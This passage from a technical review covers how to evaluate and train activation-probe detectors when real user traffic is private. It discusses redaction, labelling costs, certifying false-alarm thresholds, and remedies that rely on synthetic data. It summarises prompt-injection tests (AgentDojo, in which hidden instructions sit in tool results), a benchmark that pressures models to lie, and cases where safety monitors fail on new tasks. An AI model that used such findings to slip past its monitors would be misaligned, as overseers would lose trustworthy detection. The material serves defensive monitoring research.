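The data holder can instead remove personal details and share the rest. Redaction can work well on a large scale. Hellemans and colleagues cite an audit of Philter, an open redaction tool that the University of California, San Francisco has used on more than 130 million notes. The audit found no remaining identifiers in HIPAA's 17 non-date categories, and estimated that shifted dates put fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk.

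Dates are difficult to anonymize because researchers usually want to preserve the time between events. One option is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. But 91.4% of the notes in Hellemans and colleagues' hospital collection were written on weekdays, so someone trying to recover the original dates could rule out shifts that would put too many notes on weekends.

Redacted messages are most useful for testing detectors of something other than personal data, such as cyberattacks. To test a detector of personal data, the data holder has to replace the real details with invented ones, which makes the positives synthetic even though the surrounding text is real. The format of the invented details matters more than the particular names. Replacing names with other names made no significant difference to Hellemans and colleagues' detectors, but changing the format of patient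 names lowered the hospital-trained detector's recall by up to 19.2 points. If the replacements are tidier than the originals, the test will probably be too easy.

Errors by the redaction tool can also distort the results. If the tool overlooks an unusual address, the address remains in the text without a label. The test then counts a false alarm if the detector finds the address, and no error if the detector misses it too.

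### Labelling a small sample

Staff who already have permission to read the messages can label some of them. This is the most direct method, but it needs many more messages when positives are rare. The share of alarms that are correct is:

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of messages that are positive, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate. In the earlier example of a million messages with 100 positives, a 43% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate give 43 hits and 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 234 is correct. At one minute per alarm, staff would need 167 hours to review every alarm. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.0043%, or about one in 23,000 negative messages.

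Reading the messages that triggered alarms shows how many alarms are correct, but not how many cases the detector missed. In this example, the detector missed 57 cases, more than half of the total, and they are among 989,958 messages that triggered no alarm. A random sample of 1,000 of those messages has a 94% chance of containing no missed cases, so finding none is little evidence that the detector misses few. Staff would have to read about 17,000 messages, on average, to find one.

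Staff can make the search more efficient by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to match the full traffic. This works if most missed cases have fairly high scores. It doesn't help with cases that get very low scores, like the long attacks that Google's averaging probe missed.

The labels also contain mistakes. Two physicians independently labelled the hospital notes in Hellemans and colleagues' study, then agreed on a final version. Measured against that version, one physician had found 98.8% of the identifying characters and the other 98.5%. The hospital-trained detector found 98.9%. When a detector is this accurate, you can't tell from a single reader's labels whether the remaining errors are the detector's or the reader's.

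### Comparing synthetic text with unlabelled real text

Unlabelled messages are easier to obtain, and the data holder can use them to train a classifier to tell synthetic activations from real ones, as in Ben-David and colleagues' method for estimating the divergence between two distributions. The data holder should do this on its own computers, because activations can contain enough information to reconstruct parts of the text.

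The classifier will usually succeed, as Fomin's did at telling datasets apart, even if the differences it finds don't affect the detector. It also can't show whether the label's meaning has changed, because it doesn't use the labels.

Cornelius and Rinaldi tested whether such differences predict the loss in performance. They compared training and test texts using 24 measures, including word frequencies, readability and distances between sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning). The best predictors were differences in the frequencies of single words and word pairs, but their correlation with the loss in F1 was only 0.54, enough for a linear prediction to account for about 29% of the variation. Some of that comes from the contrast between tests on familiar and unfamiliar datasets, so these measures may be less useful for predicting which of two unfamiliar datasets will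 reduce F1 more.

A simple comparison of the texts can still show what is wrong with the synthetic data. Brundage found these differences between synthetic and real veterinary notes:

| Property | Synthetic notes | Real test notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 36 words | 57 words |
| Identifiers that are dates or times | 7.5% | 16.7% |
| Notes with identifiers but no person's name | 0% | 23.3% |
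| Notes with identifiers that repeat one of them | 0% | 14.7% |

The last two rows give percentages of the notes that contain identifiers. Brundage suggests that these differences help explain why synthetic notes couldn't replace real ones, though the study didn't vary them one at a time. Measuring any of them except length requires labels for the identifiers. A data holder could calculate them from a small labelled sample and send the developer a few totals.

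### Reweighting synthetic examples

Importance weighting uses the same classifier to estimate the detector's error on real messages. It gives each labelled synthetic example a weight based on how common examples like it are in real traffic:

weight = c / (1 − c) × (number of synthetic examples / number of real examples)

Here c is the classifier's estimated probability that the example is real. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic examples, an example with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4 and one with c = 0.2 gets 0.25. The developer then uses these weights to calculate a weighted average of the detector's errors.

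Reweighting the synthetic examples fails if real traffic contains messages unlike any of them, because there are no similar examples to give more weight to. It is also unreliable if only a few synthetic examples resemble real ones. Suppose 990 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 50.5. The effective sample size is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 39, so the estimate is about as uncertain as one from 39 real messages.

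The method also assumes that a given activation is equally likely to be positive in synthetic and deployment data. Shortcuts violate this assumption. In the earlier politeness example, even perfect weights would give an estimated deployment error of about 11%, compared with the actual 33%. The weights correct for how often polite messages occur in deployment, but the labels still come from the synthetic data, where polite messages are usually positive.

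### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of automatic ones. For example, a language model could judge whether the detector was right about each of N real messages, while staff check a random sample of n. The estimated error rate is:

(average error according to the model, over all N messages) + (average difference between the human and model judgements, over the n messages)

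Suppose the model marks the detector wrong on 2.0% of 100,000 messages. In a sample of 500 other messages, the model marks the detector wrong on 12, but staff mark it wrong on 25. Adding the difference of 13/500, or 2.6 percentage points, to the 2.0% gives an estimated error rate of 4.6%. If the staff and the model disagreed about 17 of the 500 messages, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 5.0% with a margin of 1.9 points.

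The 100,000 automatic judgements reduced the uncertainty only slightly because the model was often wrong about the detector's mistakes. A more accurate model would reduce it further. The method gives an unbiased estimate even with a poor model, but only if the human labels come from a random sample of the real messages. Labelled synthetic messages can't replace that sample, since the model may make different mistakes on them. The method also doesn't solve the problem of rare positives. If the 500 messages contain no true cases, they provide no information about how often the model misses one.

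### Gao's audit of alarms

Even a good estimate of AUROC on real data would not show whether a detector's alarms are usable. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audited detectors in four settings, with thresholds fixed before the final test. A developer following Gao's method must specify what the detector predicts, what one alarm applies to, which examples count as the same case, and how to set the threshold. The developer must also specify when the detector reads the activations, what the competing method is, what information that method could use, and what burden an alarm imposes.

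It matters whether false alarms are counted per attempt or per task, because an AI agent may attempt the same task several times, and false alarms add up over attempts as they did over the tokens in Google's long inputs. By the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, a 5% false alarm rate per attempt becomes 22.6% over five independent attempts, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over 20. Attempts at one task are usually similar, so the real rate over ten attempts could be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks always trigger alarms, to 50%, if no task triggers more than one. The rate per attempt therefore isn't enough to predict how many tasks will be interrupted. Gao avoids this problem by setting the threshold on the highest score among a task's harmless attempts.

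To certify a threshold, a developer needs enough independent negatives. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m of them. The true false alarm rate can exceed the budget α only if all m scores came from the lowest-scoring 1 − α of negatives, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. To keep this probability at or below δ, the developer needs:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, which gives these minimums:

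| False alarm budget | Independent negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A threshold based on the minimum of 59 negatives is very cautious. If it is set at their highest score, about one negative in 60 scores above it on average, although the 5% budget allows one in 20. With more negatives, the developer can set the threshold at the second-highest score or lower and detect more positives. Gao had 372 negatives in one setting, so the threshold could be the 12th-highest score for the same budget.

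The four settings were high-stakes messages from McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark, requests that Llama-3.2-3B might refuse, and two tests of AI agents. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in the results that a tool returns to the agent, and the detector predicts whether the agent will follow them. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent using business software will fail at its task. These are the results for detectors that use both activations and text:

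| Setting | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% budget | False alarms, 5% budget | Detection rate, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

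ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent negatives for setting the threshold, too few even for a 10% false-alarm budget. Gao counts all runs from the same task template as one case, so more runs of those templates would not have helped. A detector without a threshold raises no false alarms, which Gao rightly doesn't count as a success.

AgentDojo's 100 negatives were enough to set a threshold, but the threshold still failed. With a 10% false-alarm budget, the detector that used only activations raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). The text-only and combined detectors each did so on 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the 100 negatives, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been about 0.17%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The text-only detector failed too, so the problem isn't specific to activations.

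Another probe averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual AgentDojo attempts. But at the 5% budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions at least once.

The AgentDojo figures depend on Gao's decision to combine ten attempts at each case. With a new threshold for a single attempt, the false alarm rates were 8.8% for the text detector and 11.8% for the combined one, much closer to the 10% budget. These rates come from only 34 negative cases, and the main test had 38 positive cases, two fewer than Gao had required in advance. The results are good evidence that a certified threshold can fail on new tasks, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

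The other two settings are more encouraging. At the 5% budget, adding activations to a text classifier raised the detection rate by 26.5 points for high-stakes messages and 10.6 points for refusals. The text classifier for high-stakes messages relied on wording alone, so it was fairly easy to beat. Neither detector reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both budgets, though a developer who uses a detector only as a first filter might accept a lower rate.

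Gao also tried training the refusal detector to concentrate on the highest-scoring negatives. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and it raised fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the version that does worse at that budget. However, Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered the detection rate from 71.9% to 57.4%.

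### Why synthetic negatives can't certify a threshold for real traffic

The certificate is valid only if the negatives used to set the threshold and those in deployment are independent draws from the same distribution. Synthetic messages come from a different distribution, so 299 synthetic negatives can certify a false-alarm rate of at most 1% only for synthetic messages. A million would make the threshold more precise but no more relevant to real traffic. In the politeness example, the threshold that gave 1% false alarms in training gave about 30% in deployment.

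In Gao's experiments on AgentDojo, the negatives used to set the threshold came from the same benchmark as the test cases but involved different user tasks. That difference was apparently enough to raise the false alarm rate to almost twice the intended level. Gao's experiments don't compare synthetic with real traffic, but the change from synthetic to real messages will often be larger than the change in tasks.

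Synthetic messages may not be independent of each other either. If a language model writes ten versions of each of 30 situations, the developer has 300 messages but perhaps little more than 30 independent examples. That would be barely enough for a 10% budget.

A data holder can collect real negatives without having staff label every message. Suppose one message in 10,000 is positive and the data holder draws 299 real messages at random. There is a 97% chance that all of them are negative. The data holder can run the detector on them, set the threshold at the highest score and send the developer only that number. If the sample does contain a positive, the threshold may be higher than necessary, so the detector may miss more positives, but it won't raise more false alarms.

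A much stricter budget requires a little labelling. For half the alarms to be correct in the example of a million messages, the false alarm rate had to be 0.0043%, and certifying that rate takes about 70,000 negatives. A random sample of that size would contain about seven positives, so staff could read the messages from the highest score down until they reached a harmless one, and use its score as the threshold. They would usually read fewer than ten messages.

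This procedure controls false alarms but doesn't measure the detection rate, which at such a strict threshold could be close to zero. It also requires the data holder to sample widely, since 299 messages from a few customers are not 299 independent examples. The certificate applies only while the traffic stays the same, so the data holder has to repeat the procedure when the product, its users or the language model changes.

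## Trials of ways to narrow the gap

A developer whose detector does worse on real messages can try to improve it without any real data, with real negatives only, or with labelled messages that stay on the data holder's computers. Most published trials of these remedies use existing datasets in place of real traffic.

### Describing the expected traffic

Developers without real messages often still know what kinds of message to expect. Checkervarty measured how much that knowledge helps by generating training data from two versions of a prompt. The general version defines the concept and gives one example. The detailed version also describes each kind of conversation in the test sets, and the language model writes examples of each kind in turn. Four language models wrote data from each version. These are the ranges of AUROC for probes trained on 590 examples from one model:

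| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 |

For instruction-following, writing more examples from the general prompt did not raise the AUROC to 0.80 with any of the four writers. Going from 80 to 590 examples lowered it from 0.778 to 0.712 when Llama-3.3-70B wrote them and raised it with the other three.

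How many examples a varied training set needs depends on how well one kind of conversation prepares the probe for the others. Checkervarty gives a rough formula for the multiplier R, the number of mixed examples that do the work of one example of the right kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. A developer can measure T on synthetic data alone. For high-stakes situations, with four kinds and a T of 0.98, the formula predicts an R of 1.12. For instruction-following, with six kinds and a T of 0.80, it predicts 3, but the measured value was about 5. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value on eight of 13 synthetic sets, so the formula is useful only for rough planning.

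These gains are probably larger than most developers would see. Checkervarty wrote the detailed prompt knowing how the test sets were built, and few developers know their traffic that well. Checkervarty also used labelled examples from the same sources as the test sets to decide when to stop training, so even the general version benefited somewhat from them.

Checkervarty also tried red-teaming, in which language models look for conversations that the probe misclassifies. Ten rounds raised the AUROC by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. But the final probes were no better than those trained on the best data from the two prompts.

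### Finding concepts that the training set lacks

A description of the traffic covers only what the developer thinks of. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use an SAE to look for the gaps. Their method compares the training set with an "anchor" collection of text that resembles the intended use:

1. The SAE processes both collections, and the researchers record which latents each one activates.
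2. GPT-4o mini reads the passages that activate each latent most strongly and judges whether the latent is relevant to the task.
3. Relevant latents that are active in the anchor text but never in the training set count as missing.
4. For each missing latent, a language model writes a few texts from a description of it. The researchers pick one that activates the latent strongly and one that activates it weakly.
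5. The language model uses this pair as a guide to write more texts, and the researchers keep those that activate the latent.

For detecting toxic messages, the anchor collection had 8,637 examples and revealed 214 missing latents, including one that responded to requests for help with cheating in exams. The researchers added 200 synthetic examples to fill the gaps.

Most of the evidence in *Less is Enough* concerns training language models, not detectors. Three of the four tasks are reward modelling, behaviour steering and instruction following, and the main toxicity result comes from fine-tuning the language model. However, one experiment leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a classifier on its activations, which is close to training a dense probe.

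That experiment's test set was ToxicChat, which contains 2,853 messages from real chatbot users, 7.33% of them toxic. The measure is AUPRC, which averages the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold falls and the detector catches more toxic messages. Random guessing would score about 7%.

| Training data | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| No synthetic additions | 39.0% |
| Additions from seven other generation methods | 38.0–45.4% |
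| Additions for missing latents | 49.1% |

The ten-point gain over the first row is uncertain because Li and colleagues report the same baseline, with the same margin of error, for the experiment that fine-tunes the language model. One of the two figures may be a mistake. The 3.7-point gain over the best of the other generation methods doesn't depend on that baseline.

This comparison doesn't require labels for the anchor text, which came from a different source than the test messages. A data holder could use its own messages as the anchor and send the developer only a list of missing latents, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

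The method adds missing concepts but doesn't remove shortcuts. A latent counts as covered if a single training example activates it. If a latent for politeness were active in every positive example and no negative ones, it would still count as covered, even though a detector could use it as a shortcut.

A developer who has unlabelled real conversations can retrain the SAE on them. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, this closed about half the gap between SAE and dense probes. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) turns detectors into short logical rules, such as "latent A or latent B is active, and latent C is not". A developer can read the whole rule and look for shortcuts in it. Over 24 tasks, the rules used an average of 3.8 latents and were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than a full SAE probe. But the rules could use every layer and token, while the SAE probe used one token at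 one layer. When one type of rule was also limited to one token at one layer, it was 7.6 points less accurate than the probe.

### Adding an instruction for the probe to read

A probe can also do better on unfamiliar data if the developer adds text after the user's message and reads the activation at the end of that text, as David and colleagues found in their work on typing errors. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested what the added text should contain. The main version tells the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The model never writes this response. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the instruction, and information about the class should be concentrated there because the model would be about to give its classification.

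They trained probes on three models with 13 public datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and left out one dataset at a time. They also tried an instruction with the meaningless labels A and B. These are averages over the nine datasets:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, no added text | 0.898 | 0.942 | 0.917 |
| AUROC, labels A and B | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.944 |
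| AUROC, labels malicious and benign | 0.936 | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms, no added text | 30.9% | 30.2% | 17.8% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms, labels A and B | 22.5% | 34.4% | 35.3% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms, labels malicious and benign | 50.5% | 34.7% | 42.0% |

The meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones when measured by AUROC, so the request to classify seems to matter more than the names of the classes. At a strict threshold, however, the names mattered a great deal on Llama, and the meaningless labels did worse than no added text. David and Fomin consider these detection rates noisy, but the real labels beat the meaningless ones on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma.

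Qwen also had some large losses that its average doesn't show. On Mosscap, a dataset of prompt injections and attempts to extract information, the real labels reduced Qwen's detection rate from 14.9% to 0.5%.

To see how the added text changes the activations, David and Fomin calculated the direction from harmless to malicious prompts separately for each source. On Gemma, the directions' average cosine similarity was 0.18 without added text and 0.90 with a request to classify. With the request, a direction calculated from the other sources separated harmless from malicious prompts in a new source with an AUROC of about 0.93, compared with 0.74 without added text.

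This can't be the full explanation. Any added text raised that AUROC to about 0.93, even an unrelated fact about the ocean. But the ocean fact improved the probe's own AUROC much less than the request to classify did. For Llama, that AUROC was already 0.93 without added text, yet its probe improved as much as Gemma's.

The wording also mattered less for probes that pool many tokens. The AUROC of a version of Google's MultiMax probe on Gemma rose from 0.908 to 0.953 with the ocean fact and to 0.954 with the real labels.

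This remedy needs no real data and little extra computation, but the evidence for it comes from single-turn prompts in public benchmarks. The harmless prompts always came from the same pool, so the results are weak evidence about false alarms on a new service. For much longer inputs, Google's short windows are better tested, and a cascade can pass uncertain cases to a language model.

### A few real positives and many negatives

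When the property is rare, nearly all ordinary traffic is negative, so real negatives are often easier to obtain than real positives. The data holder can use random messages as negatives without anyone reading them, as when setting a threshold. This works less well for detecting personal data, which may be common in customers' messages.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether extra negative examples can make up for a lack of positive ones. Their two tasks were detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B in MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure models to lie.

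They compared balanced training sets with sets that had 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty. For the linear and SAE probes, they weighted the examples so that both classes counted equally. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts as much as 350 negatives. The table shows how the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five best probe designs:

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in detection rate at 1% false alarms |
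|---|---|---|---|
| Emails from the same dataset | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Emails from the same dataset | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers from the same dataset | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers from the same dataset | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

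The extra negatives helped when they resembled the test messages and there were few positives. They didn't reliably help with the change from emails to text messages. A developer should therefore collect negatives from the traffic the detector will monitor.

Neither task combined synthetic positives with real negatives, which is the combination most developers could assemble. A probe trained on that combination could learn to tell synthetic text from real text. Adding synthetic negatives by the same writer would make that shortcut less useful.

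Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on the one to ten real ones. For the five best designs, doubling the number of positives this way worked best. It raised the AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real positives. On average across all 13 designs, tripling worked best. With ten or 20 times as many positives, performance generally declined, especially when there were very few real examples, though SAE probes kept improving.

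The decline probably happened because the probes learned GPT-4o mini's style. The program rejected exact copies, but the researchers read the generated emails and found that some were still highly similar. Such emails add little information and can give one real example's accidental features too much influence. Language models might produce even less varied examples of a rare kind of misbehaviour, which would be less familiar to them than spam.

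### Positives hidden among the negatives

Tyagi and Heimersheim used labelled negatives, so their results don't show what happens when ordinary traffic contains unlabelled positives. A short calculation suggests that these positives do little harm in the simplest case.

Let p₁(x) be how common an activation x is among positives and p₀(x) how common it is among negatives. If a share π of the traffic is positive, x has a frequency of (1 − π)p₀(x) + πp₁(x) in the traffic. When the labelled positives and the traffic have equal total weight in training, the best possible classifier flags x if:

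p₁(x) > (1 − π)p₀(x) + πp₁(x)

Subtracting πp₁(x) from both sides and dividing by 1 − π leaves p₁(x) > p₀(x), which is the same rule as with clean negatives. Hidden positives make the classifier less confident but don't change which activations it flags.

This works only if the labelled positives are representative of the hidden ones, and synthetic positives may not be. Suppose 20% of messages contain personal data, and a quarter of those contain only Japanese phone numbers, which the synthetic positives lack. Then 5% of the supposed negatives contain Japanese numbers, but none of the positives do. Training lowers the scores of those messages, so the probe learns to ignore a kind of personal data it might otherwise have recognised. Staff can reduce this risk by reading the highest-scoring supposed negatives before the final training, but they will miss kinds of positives that the probe already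 scores low.

### Training where the data are

If labelled messages can't leave the data holder, the developer can send the holder the language model and the training program. The holder then computes the activations, trains the probe and returns its weights, which for a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B are just 8,193 numbers.

Checkervarty's results suggest that training on examples from the target dataset could help considerably. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test reached an AUROC of 0.99–1.00, while those trained on synthetic examples of the same kind levelled off at 0.84–0.96 as more were added. The first 9 to 17 examples from the dataset produced half of the gain. McKenzie and colleagues also found that 32 examples from the target dataset improved their probe.

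A data holder could also use its messages to improve the synthetic data. When a language model wrote prompts based on a dataset's own examples, AUROC on that dataset rose by up to 0.23. Those prompts might reveal private details, so the holder would have to check them or keep them on site too.

Both experiments used existing datasets instead of private traffic. The best evidence from real private records concerns fine-tuned language models. In Hellemans and colleagues' study, the detector trained on a hospital's notes did better than the one trained on synthetic notes when tested at that hospital, but not when tested at a general practice. Training on one site's data can therefore fit a detector too closely to that site.

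Returning only the weights doesn't guarantee privacy. Each training step adds a multiple of an example's activation to the weights, so a linear probe that starts from zero ends up as a weighted sum of its training activations. If the probe was trained on only a few examples, somebody might be able to recover information about one of them.

Federated training extends the idea to several data holders. *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026) explains that each holder trains on its own data and shares only its updates to the model. For a probe, a central server sends out the current weights, the holders calculate changes from their own messages, and the server averages those changes to update the weights, then repeats the process. If each holder takes one step per round over all its messages, and the server averages the changes in proportion to the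 number of messages, the result is the same as training on all the data together. All the holders must use the same language model and layer, because otherwise the probe's weights would apply to different activations.

The closest trials use detectors in federated training but don't train an activation detector this way. *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (2025) fine-tunes a safety classifier on 20,000 examples and uses it in federated training of a chat model. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a probe on participants' updates to identify malicious participants. That probe learns from simulated training runs, so it could also fail if real participants behave differently from the simulated ones.

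Differential privacy limits how much one message can affect the published result. Adding or removing a message can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, usually with a small allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε gives more protection. The training program enforces the limit by shortening any example's update that exceeds a maximum length and adding random noise to the sum of the updates.

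The noise added for differential privacy reduces accuracy most when real examples are scarce. Suppose an update has 8,192 numbers and a maximum length of 1. The typical size of each number is at most 1/√8192, or about 0.011. If the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number in the sum of 32 updates, the noise in the average is 1/32, or about 0.031, nearly three times that size. With 10,000 updates, the noise falls to 0.0001. The holder must also decide whether to protect single messages or whole customers, since a customer who sent 100 messages has more influence than a single message.

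A brief literature search found no trials of federated or differentially private training for activation detectors, but it could have missed some.

| Remedy | Real data needed | Shift addressed | Measured gain | Tested on real traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the expected traffic in the prompt | None, but knowledge of the traffic | New kinds of conversation | AUROC +0.03 to +0.11 for high stakes, +0.03 to +0.18 for instruction-following, −0.03 to +0.03 for harmful replies | No |
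| Write examples for missing SAE latents | Unlabelled text similar to the traffic | Missing concepts | AUPRC +3.7 points over the best other generation method | Yes, chatbot users' messages |
| Add a request to classify | None | Unfamiliar malicious prompts | AUROC +0.01 to +0.04; detection rate at 1% false alarms +4.5 to +24.2 points | No |
| Pool over short windows | None | Longer inputs | Missed long attacks fell from 99% with a plain average to 3% | Partly: real coding requests with added code |
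| Retrain the SAE on chat data | Unlabelled conversations | Text unfamiliar to the SAE | About half the gap to dense probes closed | No |
| Add many negatives | Ordinary messages and 1–10 positives | None reliably | AUROC about +0.05 on familiar data; mixed on unfamiliar data | No |
| Generate positives from real ones | 1–10 positives | Too few positives | AUROC +0.026 on familiar data | No |
| Train on site | Labelled messages that stay with the holder | Any that the messages represent | AUROC of 0.99–1.00, against 0.84–0.96 with synthetic data | Not for activation detectors; yes for fine-tuned models on clinical notes |
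| Federated training | Labelled messages at several holders | Differences between holders | No trial found | No trial found |
| Differential privacy | Many labelled messages | None; it protects privacy | No trial found | No trial found |
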